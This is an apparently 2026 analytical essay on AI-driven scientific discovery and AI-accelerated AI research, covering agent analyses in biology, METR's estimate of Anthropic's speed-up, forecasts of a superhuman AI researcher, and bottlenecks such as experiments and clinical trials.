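The definition is hard to use in calculations. Lattice physicists normally rely on Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer samples force fields at random, picking the more important ones more often. Each field must have a positive weight to serve as its probability, but in this definition the weights have phases, so they can't be used that way. Witten says a computer could run his version in principle, but not with Monte Carlo methods in practice. Craig says much the same about his own.

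The result is therefore a proposal. Its mathematics is well supported, but it predicts no new particle or measurement, so experiments cannot confirm it yet. If it holds up, physicists will better understand what the Standard Model is.

### Mouse brain data in 32 minutes

Discovery in biology usually starts with collecting data. In March 2026, PerturbAI, a company in San Francisco, released an atlas of the mouse brain. Its scientists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt genes in the brains of living mice, then measured which genes were active in each cell. Comparing cells with and without a disruption shows what the gene normally affects. Orelli (2026), in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*, reports that the atlas covers more than 7.7 million cells from 74 mice, with disruptions to 1,947 genes linked to disease, or about 4,000 cells per gene. PerturbAI rounds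 the total to 8 million and says the cells include hundreds of types of neuron.

This is very probably the data used in a study that OpenAI described on 15 November. Researchers working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a research institute in California, used thousands of agents to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If the agents covered every gene in the atlas, they analysed about one per second. They linked the effects of the disruptions to published papers and suggested biological mechanisms that might explain those effects.

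The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. On one prediction task, the best of its ten answers beat more than 95% of human experts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. However, a biologist given ten answers wouldn't know which was best without an experiment.

Scientists chose the question, largely before any agent started, when they decided which genes to disrupt. OpenAI's *Decoding Biological Intelligence* lists the neuroscientist Xin Jin as a co-founder of one partner, PerturbAI, and an associate professor at the other, Scripps, so Scripps's involvement is weak evidence of independent scrutiny.

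The laboratory work produced the data but has not confirmed the explanations, which Newsroom America describes as possible mechanisms for scientists to test. They could easily include many false leads. With 1,947 genes and, say, 100 types of cell, there are almost 195,000 combinations in which to look for an effect. If chance produced a convincing pattern in one of every thousand, there would be about 195 such patterns, and a model drawing on the whole literature could probably produce a plausible explanation for most of them. Scientists can test an explanation by disrupting the gene in more mice and checking whether the predicted effect appears.

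In 32 minutes, the agents did a slow part of the work, reading and making connections, but the laboratory still had to run the experiments. That could be very useful if the agents ranked the explanations well, but a bad ranking would leave the laboratory with a longer list to work through than before.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic's agents had more freedom. The company formed a biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) is the fullest account of how the search worked.

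In a single research brief, Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, and bacteria often use them to fight off viruses. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

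The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 agent sessions, which headlines reported as "950 agents", and 215.6 million tokens, about 1/600 of the number OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside the enzymes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One report came from a detour an agent took while reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system matched and searched published papers before reporting the find.

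Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a short, evenly spaced repeat. CRISPR, which began as a natural defence in bacteria, also has an array of repeats, but ART lacks the set of genes found near CRISPR's array. Only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to investigate ART, though it's only a guess that ART can do the same.

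Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In earlier published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, which suggests that they do something. But the team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, so any function for the system is still a vague hypothesis.

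Even the novelty is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found this pattern, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. He had often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, but he has stopped using Claude. The quarrel over Navier–Stokes similarly gave mathematicians a reason to be careful with OpenAI's tools. The press was still covering the CRISPR dispute on 8 October (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

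If Mestre's team was first and Anthropic's denial is right, the agents independently rediscovered something experts had already found. The finding would not be new to science, but it would be nearly as good evidence of what agents can do as a new discovery. If the model had somehow picked up the pattern from Mestre's chats, the result would lose most of its value both as a discovery and as evidence of what agents can do.

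A less famous result from Anthropic has better experimental support. In August the company reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that some of the designs beat those of human experts and that two outside laboratories tested the binders.

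Binders are easier to confirm than ART because their designer states in advance what they should do. The laboratory makes the protein, mixes it with the target and measures whether they stick. Nobody knows what ART does, so its discoverers first have to work out what to measure. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that checking results is more complicated and expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics. To become a medicine, a working binder would also have to be safe and effective in patients.

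### Searching for antibiotics

César de la Fuente's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania searches the genomes of living and extinct organisms for molecules that might kill drug-resistant microbes, and people stay in charge throughout. Bacterial resistance to drugs was associated with about five million deaths in 2021, according to OpenAI's *How a researcher uses Codex and ChatGPT* (2026).

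De la Fuente treats DNA as a kind of code that a program can search. His team uses ChatGPT and Codex to build the algorithms that pick out promising molecules. People then make the molecules in the laboratory and test them. Codex also does simpler tasks, such as writing a script that plots the results of every experiment in the same way. It also lets people who have never programmed take part in the work.

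In OpenAI's *Accelerating antibiotic discovery with ChatGPT*, de la Fuente says that discoveries that used to take five or six years now take his team "a few hours". He means finding candidate molecules, which must still be shown to kill bacteria in a dish and then go through animal tests and years of clinical trials.

It is also hard to tell how much of the speed-up is due to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How Scientists Use ChatGPT to Accelerate Drug Discovery* describes de la Fuente as the developer of the first computer-designed antibiotic that worked in animals, which he developed before ChatGPT existed. A coding assistant may well help a lot when a specialist already has good methods for searching genomes, but those earlier methods also contributed to the fall from years to hours.

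Here AI is a helper, which is the most modest sense in which a machine can discover science. Most of the current benefit may also come from this kind of use. De la Fuente's laboratory can test what it finds, so a better search leads directly to better experiments.

### What OpenAI's survey of scientists can show

De la Fuente is one enthusiastic user whom OpenAI chose to feature. The company published a broader survey on 16 November, the day after it launched its science blog. According to OpenAI's *Science* page, the survey covers more than 1,800 scientists and looks at how they use ChatGPT in their daily work, how productive they say they are and what discoveries they expect.

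The survey's main weakness is that it is about ChatGPT and its respondents were scientists who use ChatGPT. Its size is adequate, because with a random sample of 1,800 people, chance alone would rarely shift a percentage by more than two or three points.

Suppose 1,000 scientists try a tool. It saves time for 300, who all keep using it. It doesn't help the other 700, and 600 of them stop using it. In a survey of the remaining 400 users, 75% would say it saves them time, although it helped only 30% of those who tried it. I made these numbers up, and the real bias could be much smaller, but surveying more current users wouldn't remove it.

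Self-reported productivity is also weak evidence, because a scientist can easily notice that an afternoon's coding now takes ten minutes but will find it much harder to notice time lost to a wrong reference or a bad idea that looked good. It is harder still to tell whether the year produced more discoveries. Expectations are even weaker evidence, because scientists who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it.

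The survey can still be a good guide for anyone who wants to copy how enthusiastic users work. OpenAI has a better opportunity to measure the effect on science. On the day it published the survey, it expanded a programme to offer 200,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. If more people apply than it can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the accepted and rejected applicants later publish.

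### Can an AI be the discoverer?

Anthropic credits Claude with the discovery in the title of its post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), and writes that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's case rests partly on history. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and made the biotechnology industry possible, and CRISPR were both discovered because someone noticed something odd in bacteria. On this reasoning, if people got credit for noticing the oddity, Claude should too.

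The critics in MIT Technology Review see discovery as collective work, in which an AI system is one more tool, like a microscope. The article acknowledges that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is real scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. But once a company insists that the AI itself made a discovery, people can only call it a breakthrough or a failure, and they overlook the useful work in between.

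Both sides can cite the ART search as evidence. Biologists had spent decades collecting the DNA in the database, and Anthropic's scientists decided to look for reverse transcriptases in it. Over the next 21.5 hours, the agents chose the tasks, reviewed one another's work and spotted the repeats. People then read the 19 reports and ran the experiments.

"Autonomously" is a fair word for those 21.5 hours, and the comparison with a microscope is a poor one. The AI went beyond the material it was assigned, found something strange elsewhere and checked the literature to see whether anyone had reported it. A supervisor would presumably credit a graduate student who did the same with spotting the pattern.

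It is a poor word for the whole project, and Anthropic partly concedes this in its own post. The company writes that it wants a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which is close to how the critics describe science.

The collective view of science can't settle the matter on its own, though, because it applies equally to people. Every human discoverer has relied on colleagues, instruments and other people's data, and we still credit some of them with discoveries. If relying on others rules out Claude, it also rules out most Nobel laureates. Perhaps it should, but then the argument is about how we give credit in general.

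The biologist Lucas Harrington made a stronger objection in a widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review quotes Harrington as saying that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. His objection would apply equally if a person had found ART, so it doesn't address whether a machine deserves credit.

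CRISPR's history supports his view more than Anthropic's. Researchers in Japan came across the repeats in 1987. An experiment confirmed that they help bacteria resist viruses only in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. Most of what people now call the discovery of CRISPR happened after researchers first noticed the repeats, and ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987. AI may well make the next stage take less than the 20 years it took for CRISPR, but it hasn't yet done so.

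Harrington suggested that AI companies set the bar high now, so that everyone appreciates it when an AI does discover a fundamentally new biological mechanism. His bar is specific enough that it would be hard to raise each time a machine gets near it, which is the risk with a high bar. An AI system would have to propose how some unknown part of biology works, and an experiment, whoever runs it, would have to show that the proposal was right. Anthropic could meet that standard with ART if Claude worked out what the short RNAs are for and the laboratory confirmed it.

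## Is AI speeding up AI research itself?

Most forecasts of AI extend past trends, which assumes that AI researchers will keep working at about the same speed. If AI now makes them much faster, those forecasts will underestimate progress. That could help explain why a machine for scientific discovery seems closer than Altman expected, and progress could easily exceed his expectations again.

The mechanism is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. Most tools speed up work once, but AI can do so repeatedly because it can do some of the research that improves it.

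AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. Suppose the first model makes research 50% faster than it was without AI, the next makes it 75% faster, and the one after that 87.5%. Each model adds half as much as the one before, so the speed levels off at twice what it was without AI. If each model added more than the last, the speed would keep climbing until something else limited it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says that some observers expect fully automated AI research and possibly a rapid acceleration, while others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

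### Code, tasks and overall progress

A company can measure the share of its code that AI writes, how much faster AI makes particular tasks, or how much faster its models are improving. People often treat these as the same thing. The third matters most for forecasts and is the hardest to measure.

The share of code written by AI is the weakest evidence. AI could write 90% of a company's code without making the company any faster, if people spent all the time they saved on checking it. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, describes a study in which autonomous agents increased the lines of code developers could write by 741%. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, rose by only 65%, and software releases by 20%. The researchers explain this with a "weak-link hypothesis" that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and can't do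 it much faster than before.

The same thing happens within one researcher's job. If coding takes 40 of every 100 hours and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 64 hours, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

Faster researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If, for illustration, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research labour when computing power stays the same, AI would have to make researchers 2.9 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A modest-sounding speed-up in overall progress can therefore require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity.

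### OpenAI's research intern

On 29 September, Altman told 2,500 developers at DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference in San Francisco, "We now have an AI research intern." He said the company had reached this goal a few weeks earlier. The evidence was in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's 6 September report on its own research organisation.

Much of that report covers how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

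The 3.1 figure measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count the same as eight hours spent fixing an important bug. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also found that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since January 2025, when it began counting. But its computing power had grown a lot too, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Computing power was still scarce, and researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for it. When new security rules in August restricted work on the Astra model, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, and researchers moved about 85% of what this freed up to other models.

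The company sorted the agents' work into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Some of the best evidence that agents save time is that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

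OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of various lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so some of the improvement could have come from them learning what agents are good at.

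According to Constantin, OpenAI research lead Tejal Patwardhan gave a more impressive-sounding figure at DevDay, saying that the company's models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Parolari (2026), in *OpenAI dijo hace un año que tendría un “becario” de investigación*, notes that OpenAI gave too little detail to compare this with the September report. The two could easily be consistent. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, and 45% of those successes needed no intervention, they would complete 36% alone.

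OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. Its figures vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. So an average success rate can hide a task that still delays the whole project.

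OpenAI probably reached its goal as it defined it. The definition requires only "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them a few days long. It allows human intervention and sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that completes some of the longer tasks with help would meet it. Agents had also worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for days, although that was mathematics rather than AI research.

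The text of the September report gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, which are the hardest part of the definition and the part with the least public evidence. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment. That is a good reason to want an outside test, but OpenAI also reported how often people had to step in, which a company trying to flatter itself would probably have left out.

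OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity, and that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but its September report gave no figure for the speedup.

### Can an agent run a whole AI research project?

In October the research group Epoch AI published early results from a test of something much closer to an automated AI researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which recent frontier models were asked to invent a better way of training AI. The agents could run real experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a human-written paper that the agents had never seen.

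The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. That is low, but the test covered only one innovation, and testing several others might give a different result. A company can also use a better model and far more computing power than Epoch AI could. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning. Agents can speed up research a good deal by doing the work that surrounds an idea, even if they are still poor at coming up with one.

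### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion than OpenAI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google's case shows why the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to overall progress.

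On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four between 13 October and 18 November. AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that this work ran without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

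Both statements can be true. Progress in AI may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If Google's progress would have slowed to 80% of its usual rate, but help from AI made it 1.25 times as fast, progress would continue at the usual rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, even though the company would measure no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about how often Google releases models, which can change even if the best model keeps improving at the same rate.

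Timing may also explain some of the difference, since three of the four models came out after Argon. The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon itself. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, not to AI's help with the research.

The October finding is better evidence about speed than Kavukcuoglu's statement, because Google compared its progress with a past trend and Kavukcuoglu gave no number. Google also has reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview, so it makes sense to discount both a little.

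### Anthropic's faster pace

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

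METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

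Unreleased models make a big difference to this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend. He thinks that explanation no longer works once internal models are included. A speed-up could therefore begin inside a company months before anyone outside could see it.

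The public can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR relied on that evidence as well as on the index, so its full case may be stronger than the published one. But METR was very uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

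Anthropic's public statement was less alarming than METR's. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "about two" would have been more informative.

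METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon. So Anthropic may well have doubled its pace while people were still doing the most important work. That is roughly what one would expect from Epoch AI's test.

### The forecasters move to 2027

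Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's report the biggest single reason.

Their main milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

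They estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures give about the same answer. If the old rate is 1, the measured rate is 1.9, and adding 80% of the 0.9 increase (about 0.7) to the old rate gives 1.7. The group then used several methods to estimate a date from this and other data.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
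| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the change in November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Superhuman AI needn't mean the same thing as a Superhuman AI Researcher. If METR's report was also behind Sentinel's change, the two revisions together aren't much stronger evidence than either alone.

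The AI Futures Project has changed its mind in both directions before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measurements, so both could be right, but it would be odd for AI to be less capable than the scenario predicted and yet more useful for research. Either moderately capable models help more than the group had expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

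### From one company's speed-up to a date

Getting from METR's estimate to a date in 2027 requires assuming that Anthropic really has doubled its pace, that AI caused most of the change, that the speed-up will continue or grow, and that higher benchmark scores will turn into the ability to replace top researchers. Each assumption is plausible, but a forecast that needs all four is much less certain than any one of them.

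The doubling depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

An acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. When an earlier Anthropic model beat the trend, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether the company had been catching up after falling behind, or had made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. METR's data seem to rule out compute as the cause of the newer acceleration, but not catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration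 on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. People can speed up progress by inventing a better kind of model without help from AI.

Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters even more. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher requires as much further progress as four years would have brought at the old pace. The four years are only a guess, made so the dates can be calculated. The table shows when that progress would be complete, starting from mid-November 2026.

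| Speed now, compared with the old pace | If the speed stays the same | If the speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | July 2030 | September 2028 |
| 1.4 | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| 1.9 | December 2028 | March 2028 |
| 2.9 | April 2028 | November 2027 |

METR's range of estimates moves the date by more than two years if the speed is constant, but by only ten months if the speed doubles every year, because most of the progress then comes from the later, faster part. So someone who believes in strong feedback needs good evidence that the feedback will continue, but doesn't need a very accurate estimate of the current speed.

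Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it ruled out. A single estimate of the current speed-up also can't show how quickly it is growing. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, its predicted dates moved later, because growth between those months was slower than the model had assumed.

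February 2027 is the least convincing date in the group's forecast. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the runs that match means relying on the extreme end of a model that had just made a bad prediction. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The low probability is also a slight reason to doubt the measurement itself.

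The simpler methods don't have that problem, and most of them give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or its benchmarks exaggerate its progress, more than one method will be wrong in the same direction.

The last assumption, that benchmark scores will turn into research ability, is probably the weakest. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what to do and how to recognise success. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and Epoch AI's agents did badly when they had to find an improvement for themselves. They could get better quickly, as AI did in mathematics, where Todd had expected a much longer delay between solving known problems and having new ideas.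 But a doubling on well-specified tasks doesn't measure how quickly AI is improving at open-ended research.

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the next models will probably arrive earlier than the trend of 2024 and 2025 implies. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the public evidence doesn't make it more likely than not. Another year of data from several companies would help a lot, if there are still benchmarks hard enough to provide it. METR said that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure in public models too.

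## What could slow a discovery machine down?

Faster AI research speeds up science only if the rest of science can keep pace. Altman raised this problem on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast released on 6 December. According to EconoTimes, he qualified his figure of 100 to 1,000 years of progress in one year by citing two limits, computing power and institutions that might not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them.

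The quoted wording is more tentative than that summary. In 凤凰网's translation, a host raised the idea of compressing a thousand years of invention into one. Altman answered that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about their speed. Sanders quotes him as saying "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". This sounds more like an admission that he doesn't know than a forecast.

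He was clearer about medicine. Even if AI found a drug candidate within weeks, he said, the drug would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval before anyone could take it.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 explained why adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope. If a share $p$ of the work can go $s$ times as fast, and the rest can't go any faster, the overall speed-up is:

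$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 of them for reading, reasoning and calculation and ten for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours. But the experiments still take ten weeks, so the project goes only about ten times as fast. An even faster AI could save at most another 15 hours.

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instantly |
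|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A hundredfold speed-up therefore requires speeding up more than 99% of the work. Fitting a century of science into a year would mean fitting in all of that century's waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Altman's higher figure would mean fitting the waiting from a thousand years of science into one year.

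The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but AI could change it. A better model might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better. If the project above needed two weeks of experiments instead of ten, it would go 48 times as fast. This is the best argument against using Amdahl's law to dismiss Altman's figures. But AI could also add experimental work. When ideas become much easier to produce, researchers have many more of them to test, and the experiments can end up taking longer than before.

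The formula also describes how long one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. With 100 times as many laboratories, science could eventually produce 100 times as many results a year, even if each project still took ten years. Someone could fairly call that a century of progress in a year, but each result would take as long as before, and research that builds on it would still have to wait.

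### Experiments and robots

OpenAI's Kevin Weil expects robots to speed up the experiments. a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, an account of a talk he gave to start-up founders, describes a quick loop inside a slow one. In the quick loop, the model thinks and runs simulations to find the most useful experiment. In the slow loop, it sends that experiment to robotic laboratories, waits for the results and starts again. The robots can work 24 hours a day, and a company can keep adding more.

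Working around the clock speeds up only part of an experiment. A robot can work all 168 hours in a week, a little over four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. It can finish the pipetting sooner, but the cells take just as long to grow.

Adding robots can save more time, but it requires many more experiments. Suppose a chemist has to make ten yes-or-no choices, and each two-week experiment settles one. Done in sequence, the experiments take 20 weeks. A laboratory with enough robots could test every combination at once and finish in two weeks, but it would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024, experiments instead of ten. With 20 choices, it would need more than a million. If the model could rule out most combinations before the robots started, the laboratory would need far fewer experiments, so good simulations matter as much as good robots. Engineers can simulate a circuit very well, but nobody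 can yet simulate a human body well enough to skip testing a drug in people.

Weil pointed out that robotic laboratories already exist, and he was confident that the full loop would soon work. Altman is less sure. He expects big progress in biology and medicine in 2027, but according to 凤凰网 he has no strong intuition about how much the need for data from the physical world will slow it down. He said experts had given him very different predictions of how much better than people AI can do with limited data.

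Altman's uncertainty seems more reasonable than Weil's confidence. Even Weil's February forecast of 25 years of science in five is far below a hundredfold speed-up. The formula gives the same fivefold speed-up if AI does four-fifths of the work instantly and can't speed up the rest.

### The long wait for rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target, TNIK, and generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, which often takes several years, but the later stages of development have been much slower.

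| Stage | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and molecule | 2019 to early 2021 | Get a candidate worth testing |
| First tests in people, including Phase 1 | Late 2021 to 2022 | Check safety in healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2a | 2023 to 2024 | Check safety in 71 patients over 12 weeks and look for signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | From September 2026 | Find out whether the drug works in a larger group |
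| Approval | 2029 or 2030, if things go well | Let doctors prescribe it |

The Phase 2a results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, were encouraging. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at roughly 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, had also looked promising in a 12-week trial of 23 patients. Its developers stopped two much larger trials in 2021 because the likely benefit no longer justified the risk.

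Rentosertib needs a bigger and longer test. Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Sanders reports that the company expects to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, which probably means a year of treatment for each. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

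A trial of this disease has to be long because the lungs decline slowly. An untreated patient might lose 200 millilitres of capacity in a year, or about 46 in 12 weeks, and ordinary variation between patients can easily hide a difference that small. AI can't make lungs scar faster, but it might find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts who will benefit. Researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts what happens to patients, and regulators would have to accept it.

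If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years. If AI had found the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug 18 months sooner, making the process only about 1.2 times as fast. This figure understates what AI can do, because AI had already shortened the discovery stage. If that stage would otherwise have taken four and a half years, instant discovery would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast. Either way, the speed-up is far smaller than the one Altman was discussing.

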